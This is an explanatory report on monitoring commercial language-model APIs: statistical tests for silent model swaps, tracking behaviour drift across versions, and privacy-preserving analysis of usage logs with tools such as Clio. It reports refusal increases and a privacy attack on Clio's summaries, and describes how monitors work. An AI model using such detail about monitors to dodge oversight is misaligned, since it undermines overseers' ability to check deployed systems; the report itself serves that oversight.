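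The test is less reliable when an honest relay has changed the model's settings. Miao and colleagues kept the right model but changed its instructions or sampling. Adding an instruction to answer in lower case made DeepSeek Flash fail at least 99% of the time. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after the larger changes, such as being given a persona. A relay that fails may therefore be serving the model it advertises, with an extra line in the system prompt.

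### Tracking log probabilities

An answer shows only which token the software picked. Log probabilities show how close the alternatives were, so a tester with grey-box access can learn much more from each request. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token in return, and record the logprobs of the most likely candidates. They do this several times in each of two periods and calculate

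$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here *m* is the number of different tokens that appear in the lists, and *ā* is a token's average logprob in the first or second period. Suppose only two tokens appear. "Hello" averages −0.20 in the first period and −0.35 in the second, and "Hi" averages −1.90 and then −1.60. The absolute differences are 0.15 and 0.30, so *S* is 0.225. The tester then uses a permutation test to check whether 0.225 is more than the usual fluctuation. If a token is missing from the list in one response, the tester uses the lowest logprob in that response, because the true value can't be higher.

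The single-letter prompt "x" can reveal a change to, say, a model's medical advice because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter all of a model's weights, which shifts its numerical outputs for almost any prompt. Longer prompts improved detection by only about one percentage point.

The researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare methods on small changes. It takes an open model and produces 58 altered versions, some almost identical to the original. The changes include fine-tuning on 1 to 512 examples, deleting about 0.1% to 100% of the weights, and adding random noise. The results below cover five models. AUC is the probability that a test gives a higher difference score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

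| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices. The difference in cost is clear, but the accuracy advantage over the algebra questions is uncertain because the two confidence intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944). Logprob tracking was also far better at detecting the smallest deletions. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when about one weight in 1,000 was missing, while Model Equality Testing needed half the weights to be missing. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute and makes much smaller changes to the weights.

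At this price the researchers could monitor 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers, but none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because the weights are public. The researchers couldn't confirm the changes because they had no independent record to check them against. When they asked four providers about earlier cases, Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

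The main limitation is that fewer than a quarter of OpenRouter's endpoints return logprobs. Providers can also make the method more expensive. On September 24, 2025, requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter began to fail if they asked for fewer than 16 tokens of output, although OpenAI's own API still accepted such requests. A method that reads only the first token will also miss a change that affects only later ones, such as a setting that makes answers shorter.

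### Finding prompts where two tokens nearly tie

Chauvin and colleagues developed B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking) for endpoints that don't return logprobs. It uses prompts, which they call border inputs, for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the output. A small change in the model can make one of the tokens slightly more likely than the other, and at low temperature the model then outputs that token nearly every time.

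If the first token's score exceeds the second's by *g*, the probability of picking it at temperature *T* is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

Suppose two tokens have equal scores and an update puts the first ahead by 0.01. At temperature 1, its probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need more than 600,000 answers from each version of the model to detect the change reliably. At temperature 0.001, its probability rises from 50% to 99.995%, and a handful of answers is enough.

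The researchers prove a general version of this for small changes to the weights. How well the best possible test can do depends on a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{1}{T^2}\,h^{\top}J^{\top}\Sigma J h$$

Here *h* is the direction in which the weights change, *J* describes how the token scores respond, and *Σ* describes how much the output varies from one answer to the next. With two candidate tokens, the formula reduces to *p*(1 − *p*)*δ*²/*T*², where *δ* is how fast the gap between their scores changes as the weights move along *h*. If the tokens tie, *p*(1 − *p*) stays at 1/4 as the temperature falls, so the ratio grows without limit. If one token leads, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks faster than *T*², so the ratio falls to zero. The theorem extends this to any number of tied tokens and almost any direction of change. At very low temperatures, prompts whose top tokens tie are therefore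 extremely sensitive to changes in the model, while other prompts are nearly useless for detecting them.

Exact ties between tokens should almost never happen, since scores can take so many values. But even at temperature zero, rounding and slight variation between requests can change which of the nearly tied tokens the model returns. A tester can therefore find border inputs without seeing any scores.

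The first stage is a search for prompts whose answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. Suppose a tester sends thousands of one-token prompts, three times each, at temperature zero. The prompt "plum" gets "The" all three times, so the tester discards it. The prompt "&" gets "Sure", "I" and "Sure", so the tester keeps it and sends it 50 more times. The 27 answers of "Sure" and 23 of "I" from those 50 become the baseline for "&". The tester continues until there are five such prompts.

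In the second stage, the tester sends each of the five prompts three times a day. On Tuesday, the prompt "&" gets "Sure", "I" and "Sure", much as before. On Wednesday it gets "Sure" three times. That could mean the two answers are no longer equally likely, but an unchanged system would also give three identical answers about a quarter of the time. If all five prompts do this in the same check, chance is an unlikely explanation, because with even odds on each prompt it would happen only about once in 1,000 checks. The researchers therefore measure the distance between the old and new answer frequencies for each prompt and average the five distances.

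On a version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly tests. The closest black-box alternative, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.88 and cost $67.

The researchers then searched for border inputs on 131 of the cheaper commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. Using up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 78% of the endpoints. They could not search two endpoints because these hid the model's reasoning, which includes the first token. Border inputs for one model rarely work for another, so a tester has to search each endpoint separately and may have to search again after a change.

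In the earlier, smaller monitoring trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these changes had a public explanation. On January 29, 2026, Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model with twice as many parameters. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin describes this as a silent redirect with a public announcement. The company had listed the redirect in its changelog, but an application that used the old name would simply have started getting answers from the new model.

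### Alarm rules for repeated tests

Hourly tests with a p-value threshold of 5% would produce about 438 false alarms a year even if the system never changed, which is too many for anyone to keep investigating.

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to use a stricter threshold. An hourly test needs a p-value threshold of about 0.011% to average one false alarm a year. A permutation test needs roughly 10,000 random shuffles to produce a p-value that small. The bigger drawback is slower detection, because a modest change will rarely produce such an extreme result in any one hour.

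CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from the 1950s that adds up weak evidence over time. Let *x* be the hourly result, scaled so that it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when nothing has changed. The running total is

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + x_t - 0.5)$$

Subtracting 0.5 each hour keeps the total near zero on an unchanged system. A lasting change pushes the total steadily upwards, and the alarm goes off when the total passes a limit. A limit of about 7.2 gives one false alarm a year. The next table shows the average wait for an alarm after a change, assuming that hourly results are independent and normally distributed.

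| Size of the change | 5% threshold (438 false alarms a year) | 0.011% threshold (1 a year) | CUSUM (1 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 4 hours | 11.5 days | 15 hours |
| 2.5 standard deviations | 1.2 hours | 8.5 hours | 4 hours |
| 5 standard deviations | 1 hour | 1.1 hours | 2 hours |

CUSUM detects small, lasting changes much sooner than the other rule, but it detects very large ones an hour later. The two rules can run on the same data, so a tester who cares about both kinds of change can use both rules and accept two false alarms a year.

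Anytime-valid tests offer a stronger guarantee. They limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring continues. Many of them use e-values, which are never negative and average at most 1 when nothing has changed. One way to turn a p-value into an e-value is

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

A p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 1 becomes an e-value of 0.5. The tester multiplies the e-values together as they arrive and raises an alarm when the product reaches 20. If the system hasn't changed, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

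Two results of 0.01 in a row give a product of 25, which is above the alarm threshold of 20. But the product tends to shrink while the model is unchanged. After 100 tests without a change, it is typically a few billionths, and about 14 results of 0.01 would then be needed to raise an alarm. Practical systems need to limit this shrinkage, for example by restarting the product at intervals, but restarting weakens the guarantee. The guarantee also requires each new e-value to average at most 1 whatever the earlier results were. Reusing one baseline can break this condition, because a baseline that is unrepresentative by chance biases every later comparison in the same direction.

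*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that uses e-values. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests to an endpoint and compares the first tokens of the answers with a baseline. The comparison resembles MMD but uses distances between answers instead of similarities. After an alarm, the latest results become the new baseline.

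Leshin and colleagues tested the method with hourly checks on a model they hosted themselves. It detected a new model, a new version, different inference software and 8-bit quantization at the next check after each change, but needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The test produced no false alarms, but they don't report how long it ran, and a short run would be weak evidence of the false alarm rate over a year.

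The two trials by Chauvin and colleagues used simpler rules, both of which also delay detection. For logprobs, they compared each 24-hour period with the one before it and counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This excludes nearly all ordinary noise, but a big change can take most of a day to show fully, and a gradual one might never trigger the rule because each day looks much like the last. For border inputs, a change had to last at least four days to count.

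No alarm rule helps much when a fault affects very few requests, as Claude's routing bug did for most of August 2025.

### What an alarm leaves unknown

An alarm doesn't identify the cause, because new weights, an edited system prompt and a different chip can all shift the same test results. In December 2025 Stability Monitor detected a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Without that confirmation, an outsider could not have distinguished the switch from a new model.

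When several providers serve the same open model, comparing them can help narrow down the cause of a change. If only one provider's answers shift, the cause is probably in its own setup. In November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's version of Kimi K2 set off an alarm, while the version run by the model's developer, Moonshot, set off none. The weights Moonshot was serving were evidently not the problem, but the comparison can't show whether DeepInfra had a faulty server or had deliberately changed its setup to save money.

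An alarm also does not show whether the change matters to anyone. A method that can detect a single step of fine-tuning will detect many changes that no user would notice. For example, one of the 37 suspected changes in the logprob trial was on a model served by the provider Chutes. The names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because someone had made a superficial change to the software that converts tokens into text.

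The MMD between two versions is only a rough guide to how much their accuracy differs. Gao and colleagues found that, on a set of programming problems, MMD explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between versions. Some versions had a large MMD between them but similar scores, often because both were failing in different ways.

A cheap detector is most useful for deciding when to run an expensive test. When the detector signals a change, a deployer can repeat the full set of baseline tests on its own tasks to see whether anything it depends on has got worse. Providers could save their customers much of this work by announcing what they change. "Small changes are fine but they should be disclosed," Chauvin writes, so that users can check whether their own applications still work.

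## Measuring how behaviour shifts over months and versions

A tester who knows that a system has changed still has to find out how. It may have become less accurate or more likely to refuse, or it may have shifted a little with every release for a year. The tester repeats the same tests at regular intervals, collecting enough answers each time to tell a change from noise. But tests rarely stay the same for that long. Questions leak, companies update the models that do the grading, and providers retire old snapshots. Any of these can change the results even when the system's behaviour has not changed.

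### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known example is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. The researchers sent the same questions to both snapshots of each model through OpenAI's API, with the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1.

One task was to say whether a number is prime, and in the first version of the study, all 500 numbers were. GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of them correctly in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users already suspected OpenAI of making GPT-4 worse to save money and took the result as proof, though the company denied doing so.

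In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a test made up only of primes cannot show whether a model can identify primes or just habitually gives the same answer. A system that always answers "prime" scores 100% on it, and one that always answers "composite" scores zero. They tried 500 composite numbers, none with a prime factor below 30, and found that GPT-4's March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The March version listed the possible divisors and then said none worked, without doing the division. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that the study gave no evidence of lost capability.

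A revised version in October 2023 added 500 composites, drawn at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000.

| GPT-4's correct answers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites | about 70% | 99.8% |
| All numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The March figure for composites follows from the other two, assuming that the result for primes stayed the same.

The revision gives the original claim some support, because a model that gets 70% of composites right isn't simply answering "prime" every time. But GPT-4's score of 84% in March is weak evidence that it could test for primes, because most of the random composites were easy. About 67% of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5, and someone who called those numbers composite and everything else prime would also get 84% of the whole test right. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 was using the last digit,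 and Chen and colleagues found mostly sound reasoning in the eight answers they checked by hand.

A better test would have scored primes, composites with an obvious factor, and composites without one separately. The March version would probably have done well on the first two groups and badly on the third. The June version would have failed on the primes and passed on both kinds of composite by giving the same answer every time. Asking for a factor with each answer of "composite" would also have shown whether the model had calculated anything.

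GPT-4 had also largely stopped writing out intermediate steps. The prompt asked it to think step by step, but its average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Asking for steps raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made almost no difference in June. The answers had become nearly useless to anyone using this prompt with the June version, whatever abilities the model still had. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of capability.

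### How a series can mislead

Test questions can leak into the training data of later models. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and the models' answers so that others could check the work, but this also made them available for training. For their programming test, they chose the 50 newest easy problems on the practice site LeetCode because models might already have seen older ones. Each new model is more likely to have seen these 50 too. Tests also become saturated. When a system passes 99% of the questions, its score has almost no room to improve, and some of the remaining failures may be mistakes in the answer key.

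The right answers to some questions change over time, so the answer key needs a date. For example, polling places move and registration deadlines pass, so a model that gives the same answer all year can be right in March and wrong in October.

A new grader can create a trend of its own. Let *f* be the true share of bad answers, *s* the share of bad answers that the grader catches, and *w* the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The failure rate that appears on the chart is

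$$r = s f + w(1-f)$$

Suppose 5% of a system's answers are bad every month. A grader that catches 80% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones gives a failure rate of 5.0%. Its replacement catches 95% and wrongly flags 3%, which gives 7.6%. The measured failure rate rises by about half, although the system hasn't changed. The problem is worse for rare behaviours, because most of the flagged answers are then good.

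Human grading can shift in the same way if the rules change. For *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Proof News, 2024), teams of election officials and AI experts rated 130 answers about elections. They found 51% inaccurate if a majority of the team had to agree, and 63% if one expert's objection was enough.

Changes to default settings can also create false trends. A provider can change the default amount of reasoning or add a line to the system prompt, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in early 2026. The answers can then shift even though the model stays the same. Users experience the difference, so it belongs in a series about the product, but readers of a chart labelled with the model's name would wrongly attribute it to the model.

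Finally, the old system may no longer be available. In 2023 OpenAI kept each snapshot for only a few months. Once a snapshot is gone, a tester who discovers a flaw in the questions can't test it again with better ones.

### Keeping results comparable

A tester can manage many of these problems by splitting the questions into two sets. Anchor questions stay the same throughout the series, while rotating questions stay private until the tester replaces them. If scores rise on the anchors but not on new questions of similar difficulty, the anchors have probably leaked. If scores hold steady on the anchors but fall on the rotating set, the new questions may simply be harder. The provider receives every question the tester sends, so even the rotating questions are never completely private, which is a reason to keep replacing them.

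Rotation also lets the test follow changes in what people ask. The *LLM Civic Discourse Convening Topic Primer* argues that automated monitoring has to mirror real human interactions to produce meaningful results. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) similarly says that data donated by real users give a more realistic picture of social media feeds than simulated users do. But changing the questions to match current use makes results harder to compare over time, so it is safest to report the two sets of questions separately.

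Storing a model's outputs mostly solves the problem of graders changing over time. When testers switch to a new grader, they can run it on all the old answers and recalculate the whole trend, as OpenAI did when it recomputed GPT-5's failure rates. If there are too many answers to regrade, regrading a random sample from each period will show how far the two graders differ. Testers should also keep a few hundred answers whose labels people have agreed on, and run every new grader on them before using it.

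A new set of questions needs a parallel run, in which one system takes both the old test and the new one. Let *S*(*A*, old) be the score of system *A* on the old test. The total change from system *A* to a later system *C*, with system *B* taking both tests in between, is

$$\Delta = [S(B,\text{old})-S(A,\text{old})]+[S(C,\text{new})-S(B,\text{new})]$$

Suppose version *A* scores 80% on the old test and version *B* scores 83%. *B* then scores 71% on a new, harder test, and version *C* later scores 75% on it. The system has gained 3 points and then 4, or 7 in all. Comparing *A*'s 80% directly with *C*'s 75% would have shown a fall of 5 points. The sum is only approximate, because a point on the harder test may not represent the same improvement as a point on the easier one. Each link also adds sampling error. After four equally precise links, the standard error is about twice that of one.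 *B* has to take both tests, so the tester should prepare the new test before the provider retires *B*.

To check for the effect of settings, the tester can run one version of the test with every setting fixed and another with the provider's current defaults. If only the second version's results shift, a change in the defaults is the likely cause.

### The developer interface and the public app

Companies often object that testers have measured the wrong product. In the 2024 election test, software sent 26 voter questions to five models through their developer interfaces. Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because the public uses its Meta AI app, not the bare Llama 2 model. Meta said most of the app's responses to the same questions directed people to state election authorities. Anthropic said that a pop-up sending Claude's users to a voting information site would not appear through the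 developer interface. The testers replied that many apps use these interfaces, so voters may encounter the models without knowing it.

Each side was describing a real product. The 2024 results are evidence about apps built on Llama 2 without extra safeguards, and they don't show how often Meta AI misled anyone.

A much larger test revived the same dispute in 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents interim results from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The nonprofit's contractor collected 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, covering 63 close races. The prompts were Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led a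 voter to miss a deadline or make a similar mistake. About a third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

Anthropic responded that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, as NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). The nonprofit said it had found similar results on the web. That answers much of the objection, if the web check was large enough to reveal a difference. A tester could settle the matter by sending the same questions by both routes on the same days and publishing both error rates. Repeating the comparison every few months would also show whether the cheaper developer interface can still stand in for the app.

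Testing the app directly is also difficult because its answers may depend on the user's account and history. States United's *AI and Elections* describes 497 responses from ChatGPT and Google AI in September and October 2025, covering six states. A second round in January and February 2026 collected 402 responses in three of those states. This time the researchers used Google AI both in a private browsing session and through an account with a history of reading election-sceptical material. Google AI's output also changed, more noticeably for election queries than for some others. A fair comparison of the two rounds has to use only the shared states and matching accounts, so that changes in the output aren't confused with changes in the test.

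### Independent series and their methods

Joining separate studies into one trend is riskier still. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test by the company Forum AI, and ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) gives results from another. Alongside the two already described, they make a tempting sequence:

| Results from | Published | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
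|---|---|---|---|
| Proof News | 2024 | Most of the expert team called the answer inaccurate | 51% |
| Bloomberg Government | May 2026 | At least one factual error in an election answer | Nearly 36% |
| ISD | September 2026 | English answer incomplete, inaccurate or outdated | 29% |
| Gardner | October 2026 | Voting answer outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 13.9% |

Chatbots may well have improved since 2024, but we can't work out by how much from the four numbers in the table. The numbers seem to show rapid improvement, even between May and October 2026, but the studies used different questions and definitions of failure, and they did not all test the same chatbots. The last row, for example, would be 5.1% if it counted clear factual errors across all of the nonprofit's questions.

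A study by MIT researchers comes much closer to a true time series, putting about 12,000 election questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024 and collecting more than 16 million responses, according to Kulp (2025). The traits that models associated with each candidate shifted during the campaign. The cause is harder to establish, since companies were updating models and safeguards while the news was changing. Testing many models at once helps separate these causes, because an update should affect one company's models from a particular day, while a campaign event should affect every model with access to current news. This method fails if several companies tighten their safeguards in response to the same event.

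In August 2025, the ten leading chatbots gave false claims in response to 35% of news prompts from the company NewsGuard, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). A rise like this can happen even if chatbots also correct more falsehoods. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 prompts containing false claims. It corrects 52, declines to answer 30 and repeats 18. A year later it answers all 100, correcting 65 and repeating 35. Among the prompts it answers, the false share has risen from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than the rise from 18% to 35% across all prompts. Measuring false claims over time therefore requires tracking refusals too.

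The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions, and the firm calculates

$$h = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{questions declined}}$$

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum reasoning effort. In late October, the firm that published it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. The different effort settings may explain some of the gap.

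The rate leaves out correct answers, so it can rise while a model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose one version answers 40 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 30. Its rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%. The next version answers 70 correctly, gets 18 wrong and declines 12. Its rate rises to 18 out of 30, or 60%, although it gives far fewer wrong answers. The rate is a good measure of how often a model declines instead of answering wrongly, but readers who care about errors also need the number of wrong answers.

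### Describing what changed between two versions

An overall score can improve while the system gets worse for some of its users. Suppose 90% of a test is in English and 10% in Spanish. An update raises the English score from 80% to 84% and lowers the Spanish score from 70% to 55%. The overall score goes up from 79% to 81%.

Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Model ChangeLists*, proposed publishing a list of the groups of inputs on which a model has improved or got worse. The tester runs both versions on the same inputs, looks for groups where the results differ, and describes what the inputs in each group have in common. In real updates to commercial machine-learning services, the researchers found 63 cases in which overall performance improved but performance on one such group got worse. Because the search checks many groups, it will also turn up some that differ only by chance. Testers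 can guard against this by finding the groups in half of the data and confirming them in the other half.

A list of behaviour changes also depends on which questions the tester asks. In the 2026 election test, chatbots refused, returned an error or gave no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. The nonprofit began asking the Spanish questions only in September, so a monthly figure combining both languages could have suggested that chatbots had become less willing to answer.

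Even within one group, many answers can change while the score changes little. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy on a medical exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4% between March and June, while 12.2% of its answers changed. As many as 8.2% of the answers could therefore have gone from right to wrong, while 4% went from wrong to right. A hospital that had checked the March answers would need to know which ones had changed, and how many change when the same version is run twice. The researchers measured both kinds of change for GPT-3.5 on an opinion survey. Between March and June, 27% of its opinions changed, compared with 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version.

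Testers of systems that write text have to measure more than accuracy. They can compare the length, tone and format of answers without deciding which ones are correct. They can also compare the sources that answers cite, since an error rate would not reveal a change in these. Gardner reports that chatbots cited social media more often than campaign websites over the whole study, but in October cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as social media.

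Miao and colleagues point out that lists of performance changes can't identify the model behind an endpoint or show what share of requests went to a substitute. They can still be very informative about its behaviour. The 2023 results for GPT-4 make a short change list:

| Task | March | June | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that runs as delivered | 52% | 10% | June version added formatting marks |
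| Code that runs after removing extra text | 52% | 70% | More solutions were correct |
| Opinion questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% | June version usually declined |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% | More refusals, with less explanation |
| Sensitive questions answered when a user tries to bypass the safety rules | 78% | 31% | Better resistance to one known attack |
| Multi-step questions answered correctly by a search tool | 1.2% | 37.8% | Failures in March included answers in a format the tool couldn't read |

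An average of the six rows would mean very little, because a lower number is better in some rows and worse in others. Even the two rows about code lead to opposite conclusions. A company whose software removed the formatting marks would have gotten better code from the June version, while one that ran the code as delivered would have seen its product break.

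## Watching real use through logs, classifiers and incident reports

Test questions show how a system responds to testers, but learning how it responds to other users requires looking at real conversations. No one has a complete record of these.

### Who can see what

| Who | What they can see | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | How it trained the model, and conversations on its own services | Conversations on other companies' servers |
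| Cloud host | Traffic, errors and server faults, and sometimes the text | What a product does with the answers |
| Deployer | Its own instructions, its users' requests and their complaints | Changes to the model, and the same fault at other deployers |
| User | Their own conversations and what happened afterwards | Hidden instructions, filters and other people's conversations |
| Outside researcher | Their own tests, and conversations that people donate or publish | Nearly everything else |

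Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer to take a medicine twice as often as is safe. The pharmacy has a log of the conversation but no reason to read it. The customer feels ill and may never suspect that the advice was the cause. If the pharmacy uses the model through a cloud host, the model's developer may not have the log. A second pharmacy whose chatbot gives the same advice won't hear about the first case.

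Rao and colleagues give several reasons why information about real use stays split between organizations. A developer learns how people use its model in other companies' products only if those companies monitor the use and share what they find. Logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and its promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. Employers can't see how staff use AI for work through personal accounts.

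Even a provider's study of its own records leaves out some use. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 17 million messages from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations. The data exclude the same workers' personal accounts and any software their employers built on OpenAI's API.

### From a conversation to a banned account

Monitoring starts with logs, which *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) defines as any records that an AI system generates in use, including messages, answers, intermediate reasoning, tool results, times and error codes. Automatic checks, or "scanners", can read these logs while the model is working or afterwards. A live check can block an answer but has to be quick. If the check runs later, it can examine the whole conversation and compare it with others, but the user already has the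 answer.

Thorough checks take a lot of compute, so a provider may run a lightweight classifier on every conversation and a better one on a sample. Sampling works well for common behaviour but can miss rare behaviour. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, a random 1% sample contains one of them on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. The same sample would contain about 100 conversations from a spam campaign of 10,000.

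Grouping similar conversations can reveal a campaign like that even when each message looks innocent. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool that Anthropic built for this. The tool found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff with permission to read flagged conversations investigated the accounts, decided that they were working together and removed them. The tool also led Anthropic to accounts that were reselling access to Claude, a trade that Zhang and colleagues later audited from the buyer's side. Anthropic does not ban anyone based on a Clio group alone.

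For this safety work, Anthropic switches off some of Clio's privacy protections. The tool keeps small groups and can link its results to individual accounts. Only a few employees may see these results. Anything Anthropic publishes comes from a more restricted version.

### Summaries that hide the individual

In the restricted version of Clio, a language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups answers whose numbers are close together. Clio drops any group with too few accounts or conversations. A second model names and describes the remaining groups, and another check removes descriptions that still contain private information. Analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group, but not the conversations themselves.

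Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. Accuracy is probably lower in everyday use, because real conversations wander between topics more than artificial ones written to fit a category. Clio is cheap, at about $49 per 100,000 conversations, but it finds only patterns that many conversations share. Its designers say it can miss a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

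Other companies have similar systems. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified about 5.5 million sessions with Microsoft's workplace assistant, M365 Copilot, without anyone reading them. Every published figure covers at least five users from five customer organisations. The study excludes schools, universities and data that has to stay in the European Union. Like OpenAI's study of organisations, it describes what people use AI for, so it is of limited help in finding out how often the AI fails them.

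Companies also choose what to publish. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent usage reports from two AI companies never mention erotic conversations, although plenty of other evidence shows people have them. The companies may have counted them under a broader heading. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel made a more general complaint to Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*: "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

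In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, design their own studies with Clio (now called Anthropic Insights). Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company could review the results for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that might help people break its rules, but couldn't stop the groups from publishing unwelcome findings. Anthropic also called the pilot slow and resource-intensive.

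The researchers saw only categories and percentages, so they had little chance of noticing a badly worded question. They could practise on WildChat's public conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains, for example, that if a question asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will report a fault every time, which makes problems look far more common than they are. The instructions for describing groups are also slightly biased towards descriptions that clearly name harmful behaviour. Anthropic withheld one question from the Oxford results because it suspected that poor wording had distorted the answers.

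The privacy of the summaries is in dispute. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks with the pilot's results, and the team couldn't identify any user. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they could recover the medical history in up to 65% of cases. The attack depends on adding conversations to the data, which Anthropic considers impractical because outsiders learn a study's dates only afterwards and most planted conversations would miss the sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that people close to an outside research team might know the plans in advance. Their result is good evidence that Clio's layers can all fail together, but much weaker evidence of how likely the attack is to succeed against the live service.

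A mathematical guarantee would not depend on a model following instructions. The usual one is differential privacy. Take any two sets of conversations, *x* and *x′*, that differ by a single conversation. A method *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs *E*,

$$P(M(x)\in E) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(x')\in E)+\delta$$

When *ε* and *δ* are small, the output is almost equally likely with or without any given conversation, so it reveals very little about that conversation. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a system at Google that meets this definition. It adds random noise when it forms groups, measures their size and counts their keywords, then writes each summary from the keywords alone. The researchers checked how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries:

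| *ε* for grouping | *ε* for keywords | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | No limit | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest privacy setting to about 300 at the strictest. A fault that affects a few dozen people is likely to be among the first details to disappear. Even the strictest setting isn't very strict, because its separate values of *ε* add up to at least 4, which allows one conversation to make some outputs about 55 times as likely. The guarantee also applies to each conversation, not each person, so someone who returns to the same subject every day gets weaker protection.

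### Why most alarms about rare harm are false

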